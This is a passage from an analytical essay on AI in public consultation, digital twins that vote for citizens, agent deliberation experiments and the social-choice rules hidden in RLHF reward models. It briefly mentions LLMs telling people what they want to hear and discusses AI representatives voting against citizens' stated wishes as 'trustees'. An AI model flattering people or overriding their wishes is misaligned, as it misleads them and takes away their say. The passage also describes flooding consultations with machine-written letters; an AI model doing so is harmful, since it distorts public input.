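A data analyst reanalysed the Finnish votes with a different method and found three groups: optimists (38 per cent), critical adopters (24 per cent) and sceptics (38 per cent). The platform had put only 19 per cent of the people it grouped in the AI-positive camp. Sitra warns that many people were borderline cases. Still, a minister could conclude that enthusiasts are about a fifth of participants or nearly two-fifths, depending on the analysis, and the cross-group scores would change with the groups.

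The Finnish case doesn't seem to be unusual. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected data from 119 Polis conversations and could not reproduce the groups the software had reported. Polis starts each new calculation from the result of the previous one, so the outcome depends on the order in which votes arrived, and the published files don't preserve the intermediate steps. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, he got the same number in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in 9, though he doesn't claim that his numbers are better. Polis also never looks for fewer than two groups, so a report that the public "falls into two camps" may reflect that minimum as much as what people think.

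Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, raises the more basic objection that by filling gaps in the table, Polis attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. The gaps can be large. Gelauff found that in conversations that keep accepting new statements, the median participant voted on only 15 per cent of those available. Grossi adds that principal component analysis was not designed for votes of this kind, and that clustering can put some people in a group whose centre is far from their position.

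The votes depend on which statements people see. Polis more often shows statements that are new, that divide the groups or that people agree with. If the first ten voters all support one statement and all reject another, the first gets 121 times the priority of the second, other things being equal. An idea that early voters reject may never reach the people who would have liked it. Gelauff reports that a programming error switched these priorities off from March 2025 to July 2026, so statements appeared with equal probability.

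More crudely, organisers can reject statements. Across the conversations that Gelauff could classify, they rejected about 45 per cent of what participants submitted, though a few very large conversations account for much of that. In Finland, citizens proposed more than 560 statements and the organisers accepted 171. Many of the rest were duplicates or too general. But Sitra also says that citizens wanted to discuss the effects of AI on society and democracy more than the published list suggests, and that moderators removed many such statements to keep the discussion on public services. This was reasonable for a consultation about public services, but it gave participants less chance to ask what AI should be for, and they spent more of their time on how officials should use it.

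### When an LLM reads the comments

Votes on short statements leave out people's reasons, and most official consultations still ask for free text. An LLM can process these answers in stages. It reads them in batches, proposes themes, and merges those that overlap. After analysts edit the list, the LLM assigns each answer to the themes it mentions, counts the answers under each theme, and drafts a report.

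The British government's AI team built a tool of this kind called Consult and tested it in 2025 on responses to a Scottish government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. According to the OECD, Consult identified themes well, sped up the analysts' review and reduced bias among reviewers, but it struggled to spot themes that were missing from the list. The analysts also wanted more control over some steps. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and the OECD reports an estimate, projected from trials, that using Consult for all of them would save £20 million and 75,000 hours.

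Missing themes are the most serious of these errors, because readers can't detect them from the finished report. Suppose 1,000 people comment on the public AI programme and 50 of them ask for help with dementia care. If dementia care isn't on the list of themes, there will be no count of those comments to check. If it is on the list, the LLM might still miss 15 of the 50 comments and wrongly include 15 others. The total would be 50, the same as a human analyst's correct total, so only a comment-by-comment comparison would expose the 30 mistakes.

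Analysts can guard against this by reading a random sample of comments before they see the LLM's themes. If 1 per cent of a very large number of comments raise a point, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

One analyst can read 300 comments in less than a month at the British rate. Even then, a point that only three people made could be left out, however good it was.

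Summaries probably lose some views more than others. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that LLM summaries often under-represent minority views, which are also under-represented in the text the models learn from. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) found that limits on how much text a model could take in at once made results worse. Those limits have since eased a great deal, but a model that can read every comment still has to leave most of them out of a two-page summary. Choosing what to leave out is partly a value judgment. A rare objection from someone who has used the service may matter more to a minister than the fourth most common complaint, even though a count of themes would rank the objection lower.

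### Whose comments are they?

Even a perfect summary would describe only the people who took part. Sitra aimed to involve several thousand Finns, not to assemble a representative sample. Many participants had higher education, most lived in cities, and more than a thousand voted only once. Sitra found polarisation "surprisingly low", which may be true of Finland, but the participants were people willing to spend time on a website about AI and public services. A bigger turnout would reduce errors due to chance, but it would not remove the difference between people who volunteer and people who don't.

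Choosing participants by lot can help, depending on whom the organisers draw from. The think tank Demos is testing a mixture of mass participation and deliberation in a €1 million trial called Waves. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes how the organisers asked residents of Camden, in London, what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care. Over 1,200 answered, and the organisers drew a panel of 41 from them at random to reflect the borough's population, so it couldn't include anyone who hadn't answered.

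Duplicates are a different problem because they add supporters without adding arguments. Suppose 5,000 members of a patients' charity each send the same letter. Deleting the copies discards the support of 4,999 people, but keeping them could make the ranking of themes depend on the size of the charity's mailing list. A good report would give both the number of people and the number of distinct arguments. With LLMs, though, a single firm can send 5,000 letters that all differ, and an analyst looking for copies won't find any. The OECD says moderation tools should catch machine-written contributions meant to alter a consultation's result. These get harder to detect from the text alone as the writing improves, so a ministry that wants to count people will probably have to check who they are. Identity checks would deter some participants, especially those with reason to fear the state.

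Polis makes it harder to flood a consultation with text because statements are short and moderators can reject repeats. But it is designed for easy access and usually identifies participants by a browser cookie, so someone who clears the cookie can return as a new participant. Gelauff dropped two conversations from his collection because he doubted the integrity of the votes.

Fake participants could do more damage to the cross-group score than to a simple count, because the rule that protects a minority from being outvoted could also give a fake group something close to a veto. In a conversation of 500 people in two groups, a statement that 90 per cent of each group supports scores about 0.81. If somebody adds 50 fake participants who reject it and vote alike on everything else, overall support falls only to 82 per cent. But if the software puts the 50 in a group of their own, the score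 is multiplied by 1/52 and drops below 0.02.

### Faster analysis and changed decisions

The cases that advocates cite most often differ in what they asked, whom they asked and what came of it:

| Case | Question | Participants | What the software did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, from 2015 | How should the state regulate Uber? | Anyone who joined online | Polis mapped the votes | Rules allowing app-based taxis with licensed drivers |
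| Taiwan, 2024 | What should be done about online scams? | About 450 people, selected to resemble the population | Moderated and summarised small-group discussions | A law requiring platforms to verify advertisers |
| Finland, 2023 | What direction should the country take? | 18,000 volunteers | Polis identified two groups | A published report |
| Cambridge, 2024 | What design rules should apply in the city's northern neighbourhoods? | Residents who responded | Sorted comments and drafted a report | Five design principles, revised after comments |
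| Camden | What would matter most if you needed care? | Over 1,200 residents, then 41 of them | Prompted people who hadn't spoken | Trial still running when Demos described it |

Cambridge has the clearest evidence on speed. The city asked residents for suggestions, drafted five principles and invited comments on the draft. Its consultation team estimated that an AI tool had saved about half the time needed to analyse the written contributions. The estimate is self-reported and covers only one stage of the work, but it is plausible because these tools are best at reading and sorting. It doesn't show that the tool changed the design rules, since human analysts might well have reached the same conclusions a few weeks later.

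The strongest evidence that Polis changed a government decision comes from Taiwan. vTaiwan, a project run by volunteers in cooperation with the government, used Polis on subjects including Uber, Airbnb and online alcohol sales. Small and colleagues, who developed Polis, call this its most consequential use in government decision-making. They have an interest in that judgement, but the Uber consultation did lead to rules. It is less certain how much Polis contributed, because it was one part of a longer process in which officials, taxi drivers and Uber also had to answer each other in public. A government that had agreed to such a process was already prepared to act.

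The same caution applies to the consultation on scams. Taiwan's digital ministry invited people to take part by text message in March 2024, and the legislature passed a law on scams that July. Given the timing, the consultation could have influenced the law, but scam advertisements were already a national grievance, and the government might have acted without it.

Finland had many more participants and a less definite result. Sitra's *What do you think, Finland?* reports that the software divided the 18,000 into "reformers" and "preservers", who clashed over subjects such as racism and drug policy but agreed on up to 40 per cent of the statements. That is useful for a politician to know, but Sitra doesn't name a law or budget that changed because of it. The 2025 consultation on AI did produce a rulebook that developers can use to train language models for public services, though that doesn't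 mean any agency follows it.

Demos wrote before the Camden trial ended, so it could report only on the process. Between 83 and 93 per cent of the panel said they had opportunities to share their ideas in sessions that included groups without a human facilitator. But some of those groups sat in silence, and one participant thought that two others had hardly spoken because they were nervous. Trained facilitators are expensive, but this result suggests that replacing them with automatic prompts makes the quietest people less likely to speak.

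Washington, D.C. has used another platform, Deliberation.io, to ask residents about its AI policy. Enríquez and colleagues list it among the platforms with rules meant to improve discussion, such as limiting how often a person can comment or requiring people to engage with others' views before adding their own. Its use in Washington suggests that a city government finds the format practical, but doesn't show that residents' answers changed the city's policy.

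These cases fit the pattern in the OECD's 50 examples, where AI was most often used to analyse contributions, answer participants' questions and translate. Most of the 50 were pilots or one-off projects, and local governments were the most active. The OECD found the examples through desk research and says they don't represent all uses of AI in participation. They probably make the technology look more successful than it is, since a council is more likely to publicise a success than a tool it dropped. A January 2026 overview by the Carnegie Endowment describes the field of AI and democracy projects as "diverse, fragmented, and boutique".

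According to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a chapter of the study, one of the main obstacles is that participation often has no connection to the decision and citizens seldom hear what became of their input. Faster analysis doesn't fix this by itself, and it could make things worse, because a ministry that can process 30,000 comments in a week can hold many more consultations without giving any of them more influence.

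A government could make its consultations much easier to judge by publishing its draft policy before asking for comments. Afterwards, it would list each change it made and the comments that prompted it, along with the most widely supported requests it refused, with its reasons. An LLM could help prepare the list, but ministers would have to supply the reasons.

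## Can an AI agent speak or vote for a citizen?

Consultations reach only the people who write in, vote or turn up. In *Augmented Democracy*, the physicist César Hidalgo explains his 2018 idea of giving every voter a software twin that could take part on their behalf.

Suppose parliament is debating a bill to spend public AI funding on medicine. A citizen has filled in questionnaires for her digital twin, and may also have let it use her reading habits, purchases and social media posts. The twin combines these with the text of the bill to predict how she would vote. She can correct the prediction if it is wrong. She chooses the twin's algorithm from an open market, and can switch to another or withdraw her data at any time. Adding up the predicted votes of all citizens gives an estimate of how the bill would do in a direct vote.

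Hidalgo wants digital twins because people have limited attention. When he wrote, Madrid let its residents vote on how to spend 30 million euros, but in a city of millions, only a few proposals got more than a few dozen votes. In Chile, a project called Senador Virtual had put Senate bills to the public for more than a decade, and each bill drew only a few thousand votes. He expects turnout to fall further if people have to vote more often.

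He proposes unofficial trials with no legal force, and doesn't want twins to replace parliament. He points out that a country could adopt the design gradually. It could start with every twin copying the vote of its owner's local legislator, which would reproduce the present system, and then move away from that one bill at a time. He also thought the technology wasn't ready, but LLMs have since made the idea possible to test.

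### Predicting a group, a person or a value

In *AI preference prediction and policy making*, Lim and Savulescu (2026) distinguish predictions about groups from predictions about individuals. They also distinguish predicting what people prefer from inferring what they value.

Suppose 70 of 100 retired miners want the AI programme to create jobs. A model given only this figure can describe the group exactly, but it can't identify the 30 miners who disagree. If it has to predict each miner's view, its best prediction is "jobs" every time. It will be right about 70 of them, but the predictions will add up to a vote of 100 to 0. A model can therefore predict a group accurately but its members poorly, and adding up its best prediction for each person can badly misrepresent the group.

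Medicine has a similar debate about patients who can't speak for themselves. A *patient preference predictor* would infer an unconscious patient's wishes from those of similar people. Critics say this fails to respect her even when it is accurate, because it treats her as a typical person of her age and sex. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training an LLM on information about the individual patient instead. The case for prediction is weaker in politics, because a government can ask most of its citizens what they want.

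We can also learn little from a vote about why someone cast it. Two citizens may both oppose an AI tool that reads chest scans, one because she doesn't want a private firm to have her records and the other because he would rather pay for nurses. If a public hospital offers to build the tool, she may change her mind, but he won't. To predict this, a model needs information about what each of them values. But predictions about values are harder to check than predictions about votes, because there is no ballot to compare them with. People can rate how much they like an outcome on a scale from 1 to 7, but *AI-assisted rational decision-making* warns that the steps may not be equal and that, as with grades in voting, people may understand the labels differently.

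An agent that has inferred a citizen's values could go further and vote against her stated wishes for her own good. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) describes this as a choice that designers have mostly overlooked. An AI representative can act as a delegate and mirror what people say they want, as Burke's colleague promised to do, or act as a trustee and use its own judgement about their interests, as Burke did. Mirroring is also risky, because LLMs tend to tell people what they want to hear. But an agent, like a legislator, has a better claim to judge how to achieve people's goals than what those goals should be, so I think it should act as a delegate when choosing goals.

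### How accurate are the predictions?

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) ran an early test, reported in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. They used data from 267 volunteers who made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals, such as curbing tax evasion or privatising state companies, during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They trained four LLMs on the choices and personal characteristics of half the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices. Llama 2 predicted 77 per cent correctly and the other models about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

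The models had seen only descriptions of the people whose choices they were predicting, and none of their answers, so they weren't twins in Hidalgo's sense. The test measured how well a person's politics can be predicted from facts like age, education and ideology. The journal version adds that the models beat a simple rule that assumes people always vote for their own side's proposals.

All four LLMs were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for everyone else. Uneven errors like these can do more harm than frequent ones. Take the 100 citizens of whom 55 want to spend the AI money on medicine and 45 on consumer services, and suppose their twins are right 76 per cent of the time for both groups. Medicine can expect

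55 × 0.76 + 45 × 0.24 ≈ 53 votes,

and still wins. Now suppose the twins are right about 69 per cent of the medicine supporters and 85 per cent of the services supporters. Overall accuracy is still 76 per cent, but medicine can expect only

55 × 0.69 + 45 × 0.15 ≈ 45 votes,

and loses. A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the twins would elect the right winner.

Predictions were more useful for filling out a small survey. Gudiño and colleagues measured how often each proposal won its comparisons, first among all 267 volunteers and then in a random sample of them. A sample of 5 per cent, or about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation between proposals in the full group's results. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75 per cent. The advantage disappeared once the sample included more than 30 to 40 per cent of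 the volunteers. The researchers didn't try to estimate what Brazilians as a whole wanted.

Later researchers gave the models more information about each person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents matched their subjects' answers to a long-running social survey about 69 per cent of the time. But people's answers change, and when the subjects retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 81 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore rate the agents as 85 per cent (69/81) as accurate as the subjects were at repeating their own answers.

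Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, had an AI system interview 90 US residents about a minimum wage of 30 dollars an hour and about giving domestic job applicants priority. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then predicted each person's position from the transcripts with an average accuracy of 82 per cent. The interviewer had asked about both policies, so the model could sometimes find the answer in the transcript. If three-quarters of the interviewees had opposed the 30-dollar wage, always guessing "against" would have scored 75 per cent on that question. The researchers use their tool to teach students to look for consensus, not to replace anyone. A student redrafts a policy, sees how predicted support changes and listens to the interviewees' reasons. Nobody has checked the predictions for the redrafted policies against real answers.

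In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran a much larger test, with less encouraging results. They compared people with AI twins built from extensive earlier data about them, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.2 on average. The personal data helped the twins capture differences between people, but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer. The twins did better for people who were more educated, richer and politically moderate.

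Much of the gap between this result and the 82 per cent is probably due to differences in the questions. Someone's view is easier to predict on a subject she has just discussed than on one she has never mentioned, and a twin in parliament would often face questions about the latter.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* objects that people get no further say over how a twin represents them, and no chance to correct it. Hidalgo's design gives them both. But a twin that is right 82 per cent of the time and votes on 500 bills a year would get about 90 of them wrong, and its owner could find those only by checking all 500, which takes the attention the twin was supposed to save.

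### Agents that argue

A twin that only predicts votes leaves out the discussion before the vote. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested agents that interview a person and then argue on her behalf in a group.

The researchers began with 368 invented Americans, or *personas*, played by an LLM. In 1,000 discussions, these agents drafted rules for swarms of AI agents that work together. They agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest permitted round, and 916 of the 1,000 policies required human approval for some kinds of action. Agreeing on a rule like that is easy when nobody has to give anything up. The researchers therefore switched to budgets, in which more money for one priority means less for another. On privacy, for example, the agents had to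 divide 100 per cent between requiring consent, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data and giving people ownership of their data.

Five agents took part in each discussion. They sent one message each per round, and after each round another AI agent, the Policy Writer, revised a draft budget. Its last draft became the group's decision, without any count of votes. The researchers measured an agent's success by how close this budget came to the one its persona had wanted:

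*similarity* = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences on the four priorities).

If a persona wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity would be 80.

Across 5,947 discussions, the researchers randomly varied the personas' instructions to their agents, the speaking order and the underlying LLM. Agents gained influence when they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, stated their persona's preferences in numbers or spoke later in the round. Whether they argued with logic or with personal stories made no significant difference. Agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less.

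Agents told to overstate their persona's numbers had less influence than agents that stated them accurately, though still more than agents that gave no numbers. This is an advantage over a simple average, which rewards exaggeration. If a ministry averaged five people's budgets, someone who wanted 40 per cent for consent could ask for 100 and raise the result by 12 points.

### Do equal numbers of agents mean equal votes?

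In a second run of 6,000 discussions, Anthis and colleagues used only Google's Gemini models and reported the size of each effect. The first two rows below multiply their estimates per ten words and per step on a ten-point scale:

| Change | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Lowest cooperativeness instead of highest | 3.1 |
| Preferences stated in numbers | 2.5 |
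| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Having an agent in the discussion at all | 6.2 |

The last row compares a persona's own group with groups discussing the same topic without her, which gives a rough idea of how much she gains from having an agent in the group. The effect of wordiness alone is more than half as large, so giving each citizen one agent does not give them equal influence. If the first four effects simply add up, an agent with all the advantages would end up nearly 11 points closer to its persona's wishes than an agent with none.

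Part of this is easy to fix. The organisers could give every agent the same model and word limit and rotate the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest a speaking budget, which would let each agent choose when to speak, up to perhaps ten times, but they haven't tested it. Cooperativeness is harder to equalise, because someone who cares more may reasonably want a tougher agent. If everyone learned how to make their agent tougher, the advantage might cancel out, but the agents would probably compromise less. Until then, the people who know how to write prompts would have the most influence, and they are unlikely to be a random sample of the public.

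If citizens choose their own models and the better ones cost money, influence would again depend partly on what people can pay. Within the Gemini family, the most capable model gained only 1.3 points more for its personas than the least capable did, but the differences between agents from different companies were larger.

A more reliable safeguard is to let agents discuss the options and then have each citizen cast one vote. Agents could still influence what people believe, as human campaigners do, but a long message would then affect the decision only by persuading someone.

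### What people thought of their agents

The researchers also ran a preregistered experiment, meaning that they had published their hypotheses in advance. The 746 participants, recruited online with quotas to match the US population, each tried three ways of setting an AI budget, in random order and on randomly chosen topics:

- **Direct discussion:** the participant argued her own case.
- **Agent:** an AI agent asked the participant how to divide the money, put two follow-up questions to her, and then spoke for her.
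- **Single AI:** the Policy Writer interviewed the participant, combined her answers with four mock interviews, and wrote the budget alone.

The other four members of every discussion were AI agents, even in the direct version. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Most preferred to take part themselves.

According to Anthis and colleagues, agents "recovered" 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. The calculation treats the single AI as 0 per cent and direct discussion as 100. On the satisfaction questionnaire, direct discussion scored 0.38 standard deviations above the single AI and agents scored 0.26 above it, and 0.26/0.38 is 68 per cent. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings usually spread around their average.) The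 same sum for every measure in the study gives:

| Measure | Agents above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | about 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The two published percentages are the highest of the four. The fairness figure is also a large share of a small gap, and it measures how fair the process seemed, not whether everyone had equal influence. The difference in fairness between agents and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance. Participants could not see that a wordier agent would have got them a better result, though 80 per cent said they were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

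The experiment can't show how agents would compare with a real citizens' assembly, because no participant talked to another human. Some participants found it hard to keep up with the bots in the direct discussion, which may have lowered its score. Participants split evenly when asked whether they would prefer agents or a discussion with other humans, but they had tried only the agents. The budgets had no effect on anyone's life. People who already used AI and liked it were more satisfied with all three methods.

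Participants who liked having an agent often commented that it had represented them accurately. Others felt they had no agency after such a short interview, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Participants with less cooperative agents were keener on the method, which suggests that people want an agent to argue for their interests more than to seek compromise. If organisers gave everyone such an agent, the agents would bargain harder with each other.

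Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions accurately. But neither perceived accuracy nor anything else the researchers measured explained more than a tiny part of the gap in satisfaction between agents and direct discussion. The researchers may not have asked the right question, or people may want to take part for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

### Would a correct prediction be enough?

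Philosophers have offered several such reasons. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) ask what would be missing even if agents worked well. They grant that an agent might follow its owner's preferences more faithfully than a politician does, and they think the experiment is worth running. But they argue that people learn to be good citizens by taking part in politics, and that they can't learn this by handing politics over to an agent.

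Lazar and Manuali also object that a model trained on a survey treats a person's preferences as fixed. Asking her again from time to time would partly solve this, but it wouldn't give her the experience of meeting someone who disagrees, seeing the matter from his side and changing her mind. They think that experience is valuable in itself and for the better decisions it may produce. In the DeepMind experiment, participants' own budgets moved by 15.4 points on average when they argued in person and by 13.9 when an agent argued for them. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It might have been larger or smaller with human opponents.

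In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman objects to Hidalgo's proposal on similar grounds, arguing that public debate helps people tell a considered view from a prejudice or an impulse. A twin may accurately copy a view that the citizen would have dropped after debating it.

Lechterman also considers an AI ruler that governs better than any parliament. Some philosophers argue that people would feel alienated from its laws, however good, because the laws would not come from their own agency. Lechterman leaves open how much this objection should count, and says many people might accept the loss in return for much less injustice. The objection is weaker against a twin that its owner has trained and can overrule, but it still applies. If someone correctly predicts that you would sign a contract, you still haven't signed it. Voting is similar, because a citizen who casts a vote authorises something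 and becomes partly responsible for it.

Lazar and Manuali also doubt that agents would preserve the wisdom of crowds. Condorcet proved that, on a question with a right answer, a majority can be far more reliable than its individual members. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if all 101 use agents that share one model's judgement, the majority is right only as often as the model. Real agents would fall somewhere between these extremes. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents assigned different political positions drifted towards their model's default positions as they debated. The loss of independence matters most when citizens are judging which means will work, since a choice of ends may have no right answer.

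Their last objection is that the losers need a reason to accept the result. I think whether they have one depends on what the agents do. If twins only cast votes and the majority wins, everyone can understand the rule, although nobody can see why a particular twin voted as it did. But if a fifth of the twins may have been wrong about their owners' views, someone who loses by 51 to 49 has good reason to demand a real vote.

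### When the alternative is no voice

Defenders of twins can reply that these objections compare them with a citizen who studies the bill, argues with her neighbours and votes, when for most decisions no such citizen exists. AI mediators don't change this, because they can work only with the people who show up. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) cites a US survey in which fewer than 40 per cent of respondents agreed that government has a positive impact on people like them, and describes a widespread feeling that ordinary people can't take part meaningfully. Lechterman reports a 2021 survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI.

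The reply has merit, although dissatisfaction with politicians doesn't show that twins would do better. A shift worker who will never read a bill on hospital data loses nothing if a twin estimates her view, and an official who would otherwise have guessed may learn something. Agents could also contribute to discussions that ordinary people can't join, either because the subject takes months to learn or because a company won't publish the information. Anthis and colleagues see this as a main use for agents, though their experiments didn't include such cases.

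The reply works only if the twin adds to the say people would have had anyway. If a ministry runs a simulation instead of a consultation it would otherwise have held, people lose that say. IPS Commons, a Singaporean policy website, warns that organisations will be tempted to do this once they learn that AI can simulate the public's response. It adds that a simulation can miss people's hesitation and the reasons for their unease, and that people judge a policy partly by whether they feel consulted.

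Lim and Savulescu distinguish between using predictions as a source of knowledge and using them as part of the decision procedure. The first use is much easier to defend on the present evidence. They suggest that policymakers could use predictions to look for objections to a policy and to check their beliefs about what the public would accept. A ministry that makes 500 decisions a year could have twins pick out the ten that people seem most likely to oppose, and then ask real people about those ten. It should also ask about a few chosen at random, because the twins will miss some objections. Without fresh answers, nobody would notice when the public had changed its mind.

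## How does AI training already combine people's preferences?

Few people who use a chatbot have ever had a vote on how it should answer, but its answers already depend on a count of somebody's preferences. Developers collect a sample of choices, predict what people would choose in other cases, and train the system on the predictions. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

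1. Raters read a question and two answers that the LLM has written, and pick the answer they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices.
3. They train the LLM to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

The reward model usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry* formula, which dates from 1952:

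*chance that a rater prefers A to B* = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

Here *a* and *b* are the scores of the two answers, and exp(*a*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *a*. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring answer has a 73 per cent chance if it leads by one point and 88 per cent if it leads by two. Developers fit the model by looking for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

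The formula suits raters who all want the same thing but sometimes make mistakes. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, it treats disagreement as noise around a shared judgement. When raters disagree because they want different things, a single score has to favour some of them over others, and fitting the formula to the data determines which ones.

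### The voting rule inside the formula

A woman asks a chatbot whether to tell her elderly father that he is dying. Answer A says she should tell him plainly. Answer B says she should first find out how much he wants to know. Answer C gives the same advice as B, but less clearly. Of 100 raters, 60 rank them A, B, C. The other 40 dislike A's bluntness and rank them B, C, A.

The Borda count, the method its inventor meant for honest people, gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place:

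| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins, although 60 per cent of the raters put A first.

RLHF would choose B too. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model ranks answers by their Borda counts, assuming unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs and a model that can give each answer any score.

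The proof in Halpern and colleagues' survey is short. If the model predicts too few wins for A, raising A's score improves the fit, and if it predicts too many, lowering the score does. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate therefore equals its real one. A wins 60 per cent of the time against both B and C, so it averages 60. B averages 70 (40 against A and 100 against C), and C averages 20. These averages are the Borda points divided by two. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as the points.

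With C's score set at 0, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. Putting those numbers back into the formula gives:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer (%) | Reward model's prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60 | 42 |
| A or C | 60 | 78 |
| B or C | 100 | 82 |

The model gets every average right but every individual comparison wrong. It predicts that a majority prefers B to A, when a clear majority of raters preferred A. More raters wouldn't help, because the error comes from the rule for combining their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that every way of training on preferences implies some rule for collective decisions, whether or not the developers meant to choose one.

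### Is B a fair winner?

I think there is a decent case for choosing B here. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 people rank A last. A chatbot that talks to all of them has some reason to avoid the answer that many dislike most.

The case for favouring widely acceptable answers is much weaker on a question of fact. If answer A correctly states the maximum safe dose of a medicine and answer B is vaguer but nobody minds it, B's wide appeal is no reason to prefer it. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones. Chatbots' answers to political questions are often bland in this way.

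B also wins only because C is included. Without C, A beats B by 60 votes to 40. C is just a clumsier version of B, so the result depends on how many versions of the same advice the LLM happened to write. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method partly to avoid this problem with near-copies, but standard reward fitting has no such protection. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though somebody still has to decide when two answers count as close.

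The opposite fault is to ignore a minority that cares strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so RLHF trains it to mention the grants less. This saves most users a little time, but a poor student could lose her place at college as a result. A rule that gave more weight to strong preferences would keep the grants in, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn, much as Dahl did, that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

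Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If 21 of the 60 who prefer A pretended to like B least, B would fall to 119 points and A would win with 120. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider this less pressing than in an election, because there are so many possible answers and the result is a set of scores instead of one winner. They cite research on a simpler kind of model in which about a tenth of the evaluators had to coordinate to change the output substantially. Paid raters who don't know each other would find that difficult, but volunteers in an organised campaign would not.

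### Losing a unanimous vote

The Borda count does respect unanimity. If every rater prefers one answer to another, that answer gets more points. Real reward models may fail even this test, because they can't store a separate score for every possible answer and have to calculate scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest version, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They proved that the usual fitting can break two basic conditions:

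- **Pareto optimality:** the scores respect unanimous preferences, as in Arrow's conditions.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority's choices on all the pairs fit together into one ranking, and the model is able to produce that ranking, the scores follow it.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use a small example to show how a unanimous preference can lose. In everyday terms, suppose there is only one rater, and she cares ten times as much about accuracy as about detail. She compares three answers. The first is far more detailed than the second. The third is slightly more accurate than the second and slightly less detailed, so she prefers it to the second. But the large differences among the three answers are all in detail, so a model with a limit on its total weight puts nearly all of that weight on detail. It then scores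 the third answer below the second, even though the only rater prefers the third. With several raters, this can happen without an imposed limit, because their disagreements already penalise large gaps between scores.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that reward models with more flexible formulas, and some simple neural networks, can fail in the same way. They find the failure most relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because many raters seldom agree unanimously but a few principles may. An answer could then earn a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can happen but don't measure how often it does in the systems people use.

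Ge and colleagues designed a different rule that meets both conditions. Hollender and Kraiczy prefer to keep the usual training and choose the comparisons more evenly. They prove that this restores Pareto optimality for the simplest reward models, but only under idealised assumptions. The result can still go against what a majority prefers.

### How much can people lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a number on the damage. They suppose that each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer, and define a training method's *distortion* as the worst case of

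*best achievable average utility* / *average utility the trained system delivers*.

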